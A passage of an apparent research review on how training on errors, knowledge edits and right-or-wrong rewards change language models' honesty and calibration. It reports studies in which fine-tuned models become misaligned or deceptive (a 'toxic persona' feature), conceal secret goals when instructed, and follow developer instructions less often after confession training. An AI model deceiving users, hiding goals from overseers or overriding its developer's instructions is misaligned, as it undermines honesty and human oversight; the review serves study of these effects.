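To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into features, each a direction in that state. They identified ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's internal state produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several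 of the other features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a character of this kind makes wrong advice more probable, so strengthening it is an easy way to lower the training loss, and doing so also strengthens the character's other habits.

These habits can vary separately. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening one of the satire features did cause factual errors. So a change of character needn't affect how often a model is right. The misalignment score in this study also does not measure calibration.

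The change was also easy to reverse. In a model misaligned by insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. The researchers count the misalignment as fully suppressed after 200 examples. If this holds generally, ordinary corrections should be good for a model's character, because they consist of correct answers.

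Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for doubt. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to restore the model's alignment, which then held through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They did not repeat the GPT-4o experiment, so its result may still hold. But corrections may differ from a model's usual answers in length or style as well as in truth, and any of these differences could change how the model behaves.

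### How far the change reaches

Models differ greatly in how much they change. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using only questions outside the training data's field. They measured each shift on a scale from 0, meaning no change from the original model, to 1, meaning the behaviour became as common as it could be.

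| Model | All eight behaviours | Hallucination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but no more prone to making things up, so even a large loss of honesty may not affect a model's factual reliability. The two newest models changed least overall, but Qwen3.8-27B may be a special case, since Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method does not change part of its unusual architecture. Ministral's high scores may partly reflect lost ability.

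In Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned across training runs with different random seeds. Stopping the training on medical data early would have prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67% of cases.

A more basic objection is that the spread may have nothing to do with character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close test questions were to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more evil the model's answer was after training. The correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. Their explanation resembles Kaplan and colleagues' account of forgetting, in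 which learning new facts makes a model forget old ones with similar representations. If they are right, any overconfidence caused by training on errors about bands would be greater on questions about music than on questions about cooking.

Honesty tests give mixed results too. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first established what a model believed, then gave it a role with an incentive to say something else. On questions about plain facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.3 for honesty after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. On questions that invited disinformation, it scored higher after training on wrong mathematics.

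In one test, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on correct mathematics also lowered its score for honesty about statistics, from 50.0 to 9.4. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics lowered it to between 2.1 and 5.2, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning itself and only a little from the errors.

### Answers that a model disbelieves

Bad medical advice is harmful as well as false, so those experiments can't show whether falsehood alone changes a model. To remove the harm, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness. A trivia answer at the lowest level might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the highest might have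 it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on one level at a time and then asked it unrelated questions. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. In all four fields, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model had disbelieved the answers. The same relationship appeared in Gemma-4-31B, one of the models that changed little in the study by Domingues and colleagues, so a model that resists misalignment in one set-up may not resist it in another.

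Wang and colleagues had found the reverse, that training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong advice. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because training on obvious errors produced more absurd and satirical answers, which their rubric counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

After training, the Qwen model wrote wrong answers in its own words, but when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the right answer a higher probability. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this internal inconsistency and think it causes the misalignment. It also makes confidence harder to measure, because token probabilities from a multiple-choice test could suggest that the model's knowledge was intact while users were reading confident falsehoods.

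The study's closest evidence on general confidence comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that correspond to traits. The researchers gave the trained models 50 neutral questions and measured how far the models' internal states had moved along eight of these directions. The shifts were largest for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and these shifts were larger the more wrong the training answers were. The instructions for writing the answers forbade hedging at every level of error, including in the correct control set, so the lack of hedging can't by itself explain why the shifts grew.

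This is evidence that training on errors can push a model towards an overconfident manner on unrelated subjects. It is not evidence about calibration, because a persona vector doesn't measure how well confidence matches accuracy. A model could move along the "overconfidence" direction while its stated percentages and its share of right answers stay the same.

### One fact at a time

Developers rarely train a model on thousands of absurd answers, but they do update single facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore chose 12 facts and prepared three sets of training answers for each. One set was true (for example, that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union) and two were false (that it voted to remain). The researchers produced one false set by instructing the model to answer incorrectly and never admit it, and the other by describing a world in which Remain had won and all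 the consequences of that result. They deleted the instructions before training.

All the models trained on a false version went on to assert it, but they differed in how much they still believed the truth, which the researchers estimated with a probe of the models' internal states. Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, those that still believed the truth more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 once the researchers left out one exception, a fact about Pluto. The coherent stories replaced the old belief more thoroughly and caused less misalignment on all 12 facts by one set of test questions, and on 11 by another.

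The researchers therefore warn developers that a model cannot distinguish a true update that contradicts its existing knowledge from a false fact. If so, correcting a confident error could put a model in the same position as one trained to lie. For example, a model might firmly believe that the Stone Roses played the first gig, and learn to write "Oasis" without believing it.

But no model in the experiments learned a true answer that contradicted a firmly held error. The researchers kept only facts that the untrained model already believed, and dropped the other candidates, all of which were events after its training data ended. The true control sets therefore matched what the model already believed, and the false sets contradicted it. The researchers acknowledge that their selection excluded the new events developers would most want to add.

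True corrections may do less harm, for two reasons. Although the researchers deleted the instruction to answer incorrectly, the text still came from a model playing a liar, and it may carry traces of that role which a developer's correction would lack. A true fact also tends to fit the rest of what a model has learned. Oasis and the club both came from Manchester, for example, and that shared background may help the correction make sense, much as the coherent stories did for the false claims. However, if many web pages repeat an error, training on the one-word answer "Oasis" may not dislodge it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend checking whether a model believes an update as well as whether it can repeat it, and the same check would suit corrections.

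### Training a model to confess

If training on unacknowledged errors makes a model less honest, training it to acknowledge errors might make it more honest. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested this with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with the model giving the right answer and once with it giving a wrong one. In both versions, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. GPT-4.1 learned to produce both the answers, including the wrong ones, and the honest replies.

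The model's new honesty extended well beyond school questions. In the tests, the model had a secret goal and instructions to conceal it, and the researchers asked it about its aims. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having the goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and almost never confessed to a goal it didn't have. Some of this may be disobedience rather than honesty, because the trained model also followed the developer's instructions less often when they conflicted with the user's (61% of the time, down from 72%). Li and colleagues think disobedience contributed but was probably not the main cause.

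Another of their experiments comes closest to testing true corrections. They picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When one copy of the model learned to call that answer false and the right answer true, the wider gain in honesty mostly disappeared. When another copy learned to call the wrong answer true and the right answer false, much of the gain came back.

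So matching the model's beliefs mattered more for teaching honesty than matching the facts. This partly supports the warning from *Knowingly Wrong*, since true statements that the model disbelieved did not have the effect of honest ones. But training on them failed to help rather than causing new harm, and the model was trained on verdicts about answers, not on the answers themselves.

### Supplied errors and the model's own

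Self-report fine-tuning teaches a model to give wrong answers, which is an obvious drawback. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by using mistakes the model already made. They asked GPT-4.1 each question from a hard exam benchmark ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. One version of the training data used wrong answers the model had given, and the other used wrong answers it had never chosen. Both versions had the same questions and format.

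The researchers then tested the models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before training. The model trained on supplied errors got 48% of them wrong, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own errors. The untrained model got 9% wrong on this second attempt, so training a model on its own errors barely reduced its accuracy. A model trained with the original recipe got 43% wrong.

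Half of the first answers in the training data were wrong, and the model trained on supplied errors erred at almost the same rate. That looks more like copying a frequency than a change of character, as in Kang and colleagues' account of blind guesses. Confession spread much further than the falsehoods, which seem to have stayed fairly close to the kind of question used in training. Li and colleagues found no significant loss on three hard benchmarks of science, mathematics and expert knowledge.

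Training on the supplied errors was nevertheless much better at teaching honesty. When researchers told the models to argue for a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, the model trained on supplied errors still distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones when questioned. The model trained on its own errors did no better than the untrained one. The gap was wider in tests involving secret goals.

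Chaurasia and colleagues examined two possible reasons. The first was that a model believes its own mistakes, so it doesn't treat admitting them as a confession. They compared training on weakly held mistakes, which the model gave about 13% of the time, with training on strongly held ones, which it gave about 65% of the time. If belief were the obstacle, training on the weakly held mistakes should have improved honesty more, but the two methods worked almost equally well. Both worked so poorly, however, that a real difference could have been hard to see.

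The second possible reason was that the model trained on its own errors had learned a reflex to disown whatever it had said, which would be useless elsewhere. In that case it should have rejected its own wrong answers but not those from outside. But both models rejected 89% of the wrong answers from outside. The model trained on its own errors also disowned more of its own wrong answers than the other did (47% against 27%), yet its honesty generalized less. The researchers could not confirm an explanation. They used one base model and mostly one random seed, and could not look inside the model.

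The two research groups define "on-policy" and "off-policy" differently, which makes their results seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues report that honesty spreads when the errors are on-policy, while the follow-up by Chaurasia and colleagues reports that it spreads when they are off-policy. For Li and colleagues, an error is on-policy if training teaches the model to produce it, even when someone else wrote it, and off-policy if the model only sees it in the conversation. For Chaurasia and colleagues, an error is on-policy only if the model made it before the training began. The original recipe is therefore on-policy by the first definition and off-policy by the second. In both papers, honesty spread furthest when a model learned to give wrong answers it would not otherwise have given, and then to admit they were wrong.

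### Admission and confidence

A model can admit an error when asked and still have been poorly calibrated beforehand. Self-report training teaches it to say, yes or no, whether an answer it has already given was correct, and the user learns this only if she asks. Suppose the model writes "the Stone Roses", states 90% confidence, and then admits that the answer was false. Its calibration error and Brier score are calculated from the 90%, so the admission changes neither.

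The training also seems to have changed the model's willingness to admit errors more than its ability to recognise them. Even before this training, GPT-4.1 readily admitted that wrong answers were wrong when it was under no pressure to conceal errors. A model could become more willing to admit errors while its confidence stayed the same or became less accurate. After training on supplied errors, the model correctly answered only 52% of the questions it used to get right. To be calibrated on those questions, its average confidence would have had to fall to 52%, but neither study measured its confidence before it answered.

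## Whether edits leave confidence about other facts intact

If a correction changes only the targeted fact, a model should be as confident about everything else after the edit as it was before. Knowledge editing allows the most direct test, because researchers know which single fact each edit targets. The result depends on which questions they ask afterwards. Suppose a developer edits a model to answer that Oasis played the first gig at the Boardwalk club. Paraphrases are questions about that same fact in other words. Neighbours are questions about the same subject or a closely related one, such as when the club opened or who first played at another club in Manchester. Untouched facts are unrelated to the edit, such as the location of the Space Needle. Most measurements cover the edited fact and its paraphrases, but only neighbours and untouched facts can show whether confidence changes more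 widely.

### The edited fact and its paraphrases

Hasegawa and colleagues applied ROME, MEND and IKE to ten models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, and the other five were versions of them trained further with human feedback. The researchers counted the true answer as correct before an edit and the false answer they had inserted as correct afterwards. They measured confidence by token probability.

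The miscalibration score (MCS), their signed version of the ECE, equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, so overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Adding the score to the accuracy gives the average confidence, as in this table for paraphrased prompts from one of the two datasets.

| Model | Edit | Accuracy | Average confidence | MCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 12.5% | 9.4% | −0.031 |
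| Llama 3.2 3B | ROME | 67.3% | 51.6% | −0.157 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IKE | 84.6% | 68.8% | −0.158 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 20.5% | 24.3% | +0.038 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ROME | 64.2% | 55.6% | −0.086 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MEND | 32.9% | 52.3% | +0.194 |

On these prompts, the score fell in all ten models after ROME edits and in nine after IKE edits. MEND, which often failed to insert the new answer, raised the score in eight models. Hasegawa and colleagues conclude that only successful edits lead to underconfidence.

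"Underconfidence" here means that the models' confidence was low relative to their accuracy. They gave the new answers with much more confidence than they had given the old ones, but their accuracy rose even more. The comparison is also uneven, because it compares a true answer that the model often failed to give with a false one that the editor had just inserted. Qwen2.5-7B had a measured accuracy of zero before editing, so its score could not have been negative then and could do little but fall.

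Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the goal of editing, though they did not test this. An edit succeeds once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, and nothing in the method makes that probability match the model's accuracy. The old answer may also keep some of the probability. In tests on GPT-J, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found the original answer still among the ten most probable tokens in 46% of cases after a ROME edit. But a token can be in the top ten with very little probability, so this may explain only a small part of the gap.

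Hasegawa and colleagues describe a help system that sends a question to a human operator whenever the model's token probability is below a threshold. After an edit, underconfidence of this kind could cause such a system to send the operator questions that the model now answers as intended.

Later edits can make a model less confident in the facts that earlier edits taught it. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) edited Llama 3.2 3B with unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with five options, so a random guess would give each answer a probability of 0.20. A single edit raised the average probability of the new answer from 0.14 to between 0.33 and 0.40, depending on the method. After 100 edits, most of them about other objects, it had fallen to 0.29 with AlphaEdit and to 0.22 or 0.23 with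 MEMIT, ROME and MEND.

Here confidence did fall, but in the new answers that the edits were meant to teach. In a separate test with 50 edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit still chose the new answer 93% of the time. A probability of about 0.3 is far too low for an answer that is right so often, so the model became underconfident rather than selectively cautious. Reddy and Kuo attribute the decline to interference between edits. These figures do not cover facts that a model learned in pretraining, which may be more robust.

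### Neighbouring facts

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, explain why an editor can't fully protect the facts close to the edited one. The weight changes that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute all have the form $\Delta W = UV^{\top}$. The columns of *V* are the input directions that activate the edit, and the columns of *U* are what the edit then adds to the layer's output. If *z* is the input for some other fact, the unintended change to the output is

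$$\Delta W z = U\,(V^{\top}z),\qquad \|\Delta W z\|_2\le\|U\|_2\,\|V^{\top}z\|_2$$

The first factor in the bound measures the strength of the edit, and the second measures how much *z* overlaps with the directions that activate the edit. The simplest case is the overlap between keys in ROME, where each matrix has one column.

An edit would leave every other fact unchanged only if its direction were perpendicular to the inputs for all of those facts, and those inputs fill nearly the whole space. In the layers that Gu and colleagues examined, they left only 10 to 43 of 14,336 directions free. Gu and colleagues also added a penalty to ROME for disturbing five chosen entities, but the edit failed to converge within 1,000 steps unless the penalty's weight was small.

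The bound gives only the maximum change in one layer's output. It doesn't show that the change is large or that it affects any answer, so evidence of harm has to come from experiments. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues edited a Llama model to answer "yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. The model had previously named the Golden State Warriors as Stephen Curry's only team, but after the edit it credited Curry with a championship for the Toronto Raptors.

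The edit still had a perfect locality score. Gu and colleagues explain that such tests typically compare only the first token of the answer, and both answers about Curry began with the Golden State Warriors. They also had two experts rate longer answers to 20 edited questions and their neighbours on a scale from 0 to 5. Average ratings for answers to the neighbouring questions fell by 0.2 to 0.95 points, depending on the question and the method, while locality scores were between 82% and 96%.

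To measure uncertainty, the researchers asked each question in six different wordings, sampled five answers to each and represented the meaning of every answer as a point in space. One part of their score, $U_{\mathrm{alea}}$, is how far answers to the same wording lie from their average. The other, $U_{\mathrm{epis}}$, is how far apart the averages for different wordings lie. They then calculated the relative growth after an edit:

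$$U=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(U_{\mathrm{alea}}+U_{\mathrm{epis}}),\qquad \Delta U=\frac{U_{\mathrm{post}}-U_{\mathrm{pre}}}{U_{\mathrm{pre}}}$$

After a single edit, uncertainty rose by between 12% and 87% in every combination of model, dataset and method. Most of this evidence seems to concern paraphrases of the edited fact. But in one published example, the edit is about a man's siblings, and the question, given in six wordings, is which actor played him. Some of the increase may therefore also apply to other facts about the same subject.

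Gu and colleagues treat the increase in uncertainty as a sign of interference in the weights, but their results suggest that interference can't be the only cause. Uncertainty also rose by 16–79% with IKE, which doesn't change the weights. A conflict between the new fact and information already in the model could raise uncertainty with either kind of method. Uncertainty is also only loosely linked to human ratings. ROME increased uncertainty the most in that comparison, but ratings fell more with MEMIT.

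A model whose answers vary more is not necessarily more cautious, because it could state each answer as flatly as before. In the Llama 3 tests, the researchers told the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. Their score counts a switch to "I don't know" like any other change of meaning, so it can't distinguish a model that declined more often from one that gave more wrong answers.

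Other evidence from related questions suggests overconfidence. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) used ROME to edit GPT-J, then tested it on multi-step reasoning questions for which the inserted answer was typically wrong. The model gave that answer an average probability of 41%, when it should have been negligible. In many cases, it gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one.

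### Damage from many edits

Editing often damages a model's general abilities, and the collapse of Llama 3 8B after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits was an extreme case. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarising and dialogue. Performance generally declined as edits accumulated, and a single edit with one method reduced a model's scores to nearly zero on every task. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that most existing methods preserve general abilities for only a few dozen edits.

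Newer methods last longer but can still fail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, in rounds of 100. General ability was stable at first, deteriorated rapidly after about 1,000 edits and had almost gone by the end. To find out why, they split each weight matrix into separate input–output mappings:

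$$W=\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The number $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the mapping from input direction $v_i$ to output direction $u_i$. The few strongest mappings held 5% of the total strength but were enough to recover about 63% of the model's performance. They were also the most sensitive to disturbance, and repeated edits gradually rotated them until they were nearly perpendicular to their original directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore remove the part of each edit that would change these mappings, and they tested this method with up to 20,000 edits.

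Standard editing tests can miss a collapse in a model's general ability. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) ran five combinations of model and method with 1,000 edits each. Three of them fell to the level of random guessing on MMLU, although every edit still counted as successful and locality looked normal. With AlphaEdit, the same 1,000 edits left Qwen2.5-7B with an MMLU score anywhere from 0.245 to 0.518, depending on their order. A study of confidence after many edits therefore has to rule out general damage before attributing a change to anything else.

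### Untouched facts

Anand's main experiment was designed to do that. It tested facts that shared no subject with any of the edits, and it measured how strongly a model prefers its own remembered answer to a different one in a document. For example, a model that remembers the Space Needle as being in Seattle might read a passage that places it in Portland. For a question *q* and a passage *c*, the measure is

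$$M(q,c)=\log P(y_{\mathrm{alt}}\mid q,c)-\log P(y_{\mathrm{mem}}\mid q,c)$$

where $y_{\mathrm{mem}}$ is the remembered answer and $y_{\mathrm{alt}}$ is the alternative. A positive value means that the model favours the alternative, and a value far from zero in either direction means that it has a strong preference. There were four kinds of passage. One agreed with the model's memory, one presented the alternative as a genuine update, one stated it as a plain false claim, and one backed it with an unsupported appeal to authority. A good judge of evidence should follow the update and reject the two false passages.

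Anand then ranked the model's decisions by the strength of its preference and calculated the AURC. If editing only halved every preference, the ranking would stay the same and the AURC would not change. A higher AURC means the strength of a preference now predicts less reliably whether the decision is right.

The controls separate the effect of editing from general damage to the model. One control added random noise to the same layers, matched in size to the edits. Another added noise at five levels of severity, the highest of which ruined the model. The results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 174 facts that the original model answered correctly and confidently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

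| Change to the model | MMLU score | ECE on MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 0.296 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Matched noise | 0.6250 | 0.313 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 edits, gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 0.299 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 edits, MEMIT | 0.6050 | 0.311 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Severe noise | 0.3725 | 0.483 | 26.0 | 0.088 |

LoRA edits made with conservative settings did not change the MMLU score, but they raised the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) about twenty times as much as matched noise did. The spread of preferences across facts also fell by 36%.

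Gentle LoRA made the model keep its own answers more often, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept what a passage said. AURC rose by about the same amount in both cases, so both edited models had become worse at distinguishing reliable passages from unreliable ones.

The error rate among the quarter of decisions with the strongest preferences rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, so the model did not become selectively cautious. Selective caution would have weakened its preferences mainly where it was about to make a mistake, which would have lowered the AURC. The narrower spread slightly resembles blanket caution, but blanket caution alone would not have changed the order of the decisions.

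MEMIT provides cleaner evidence than gentle LoRA, though Anand puts more weight on gentle LoRA. Gentle LoRA tripled the model's perplexity, so it did considerable damage even though the MMLU score was unchanged. Severe noise that led to a similar perplexity raised the AURC by 0.088, not far below the 0.107 increase for gentle LoRA. MEMIT raised the AURC by 0.102 while hardly affecting perplexity.

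The effect also appeared when the models answered freely. Anand gave them questions along with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the gentle LoRA edits and to 45.4% after MEMIT. This was a stress test, since real searches rarely return such a mix. In a second model, Mistral 7B, the AURC rose by between 0.047 and 0.149 depending on the order of the edits, which confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

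A model's preference between its memory and a document differs from its confidence in an answer given without a document. The closest evidence on that confidence is in an appendix, where Anand lists every edited model's expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU. Gentle LoRA raised the ECE only from 0.2962 to 0.2987, a smaller change than matched noise produced. At face value, 1,000 edits left the model's average calibration on exam questions intact, as the separable-fact view predicts.

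That result is less precise than its four decimal places suggest, because all the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.0025, which implies a sample of about 400 questions and a margin of error of several percentage points. The ECE can also stay the same while confidence rises on some questions and falls on others. A more aggressive version of LoRA lowered the ECE to between 0.249 and 0.272, with little loss of accuracy. But when Anand shuffled the answers among the facts, 100 edits lowered it to a similar level (0.262), so any reduction in overconfidence there probably came from the training procedure rather than the content of the edits.

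### True corrections

Most of these edits replaced true facts with false ones, in models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. A false edit has to override a correct answer that the model has learned, whereas a real correction may replace a wrong answer that the model gave with little confidence. That difference alone could change the effect on confidence. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) extends this kind of research to models of up to 31 billion parameters, but its updates also replace verified facts with plausible false alternatives.

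Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, edited three language models on real mistakes they had made on commonsense questions with several acceptable answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, there were 8,326 such mistakes. The usual approach is to train the model on only the most popular answer, which makes it too sure of that answer because people disagree about such questions.

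The researchers scored how closely a model's probabilities matched the spread of people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning on single answers, Llama scored 0.48 on the edited questions and 0.41 on reworded ones. Fine-tuning on the full spread of answers instead gave scores of 0.81 and 0.55. So a genuine correction can cause overconfidence on the edited question, whereas Hasegawa and colleagues found underconfidence after false edits.

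Qiu and colleagues checked only whether the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Llama's original answers were all acceptable, but it kept 25% of them after single-answer fine-tuning or AlphaEdit. Some of the replacements may also have been acceptable. The researchers' own editor, which applies a stored change only when a new question resembles an edited one, preserved 76%.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have edited true corrections into a model and then measured its stated confidence on unrelated questions. The closest study, *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), instead fine-tuned seven models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on correct answers. Before and after fine-tuning, the researchers asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly, and measured its confidence as the probability of "yes"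 relative to "no".

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but in six of them confidence became worse at predicting which questions the model would get right. Most of the losses were small, between 0.016 and 0.042 in AUROC, though one model lost 0.220. A separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B included held-out trivia questions:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
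|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 68.0% | 87.4% | 0.702 | 0.458 |
| Held out | 67.2% | 54.6% | 0.688 | 0.519 |

After training, the models were little better than chance at judging which held-out questions they could answer. Some more often said they couldn't answer questions they would have got right, while larger Qwen models tended to say they could answer questions they then got wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the training simply made models more conservative or more confident. When they later trained the models to judge what they could answer, the AUROC of these judgements rose above its original level in all seven models, and most of the accuracy gains remained.

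One explanation is that a model's confidence still reflects what it used to know. The model had lost some answers to the held-out questions, probably because fine-tuning interfered with them, and its confidence did not adjust. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, studied this problem by comparing versions of the same model from different stages of pretraining. They selected questions that one version answered correctly and another did not. A confidence measure that reflected only a question's difficulty would give both versions the same value.

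On *Jeopardy* quiz questions, the probability Marin 8B assigned to its own answer had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set and 0.760 on the questions where the model's knowledge had changed. This kind of confidence therefore tracks changes in knowledge, but imperfectly. The changes came from ordinary pretraining, so correcting specific errors might have a different effect.

Developers can sometimes repair the damage without retraining the model. *Continual Calibration* (2026) examined systems that return a set of possible answers and use a confidence threshold to make the set include the right answer at a chosen rate. After models from three families learned a series of tasks, the original threshold no longer achieved that rate, even where accuracy had held up better. Recalculating the threshold from stored examples typically brought the rate within two percentage points of the target. A new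 threshold would not have repaired the losses that Anand and Fu and colleagues measured, because in their tests confidence scores had become less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

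## Whether learning from mistakes in reasoning makes a model more sure

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, learn from far more corrections than any editing study has made. A program grades their attempts at many thousands of math and coding problems, and a large share of those attempts are wrong. If correction made models cautious, reasoning models should be among the most cautious.

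### How a right-or-wrong reward works

The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is the standard form of reward and penalty. The model makes several attempts at a problem, often eight, and attempt *i* earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO scores each attempt against its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{\sigma}$$

Here *m* and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two attempts out of eight are correct, *m* is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training then adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's score.

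The reward in this procedure doesn't depend on how sure the model sounds. If the correct answer is Oasis, "It was certainly Oasis" and "I'm only guessing, but Oasis" both get a reward of 1. A wrong answer gets 0 whether it is confident or hesitant, and so does an abstention, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

The reward does favour high token probabilities. A model's expected reward on a problem *x* is the total probability it gives to right responses:

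$$J=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^+}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Expected reward is highest when wrong responses have no probability left. A model can reach that maximum by putting all the probability on one right response or by dividing it among several, although Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the best solution puts it all on one. At that maximum, the model's certainty is justified on the training problems, but the model is overconfident if it is equally certain about new problems that it gets wrong.

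### What happens to confidence during training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and used its token probabilities to measure its confidence on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally sure of every answer. After training, it got 42.5% of the problems right.

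Across five mathematics benchmarks, the averages were as follows.

| Measure of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

The ECE improved because an 11-point rise in accuracy closed part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. But both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence was little better than chance by the end. Ma and colleagues also report a score that covers only the confidence bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probability but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence, so they have evidence of growing overconfidence only for token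 probability.

If accuracy rises, ECE can fall even when the model has become more confident, so a better test uses questions on which training does not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. On held-out HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%), but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

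The trained model's AUROC was 0.50 in both tests, and its ECE was almost exactly its error rate. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. So the training seems to have made the model completely sure of every answer, but more accurate only on the kind of question it had practised.

### The same questions, three kinds of training

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same questions from seven benchmarks. They compared supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer and widens the gap between their probabilities. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability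 of "yes" relative to "no".

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

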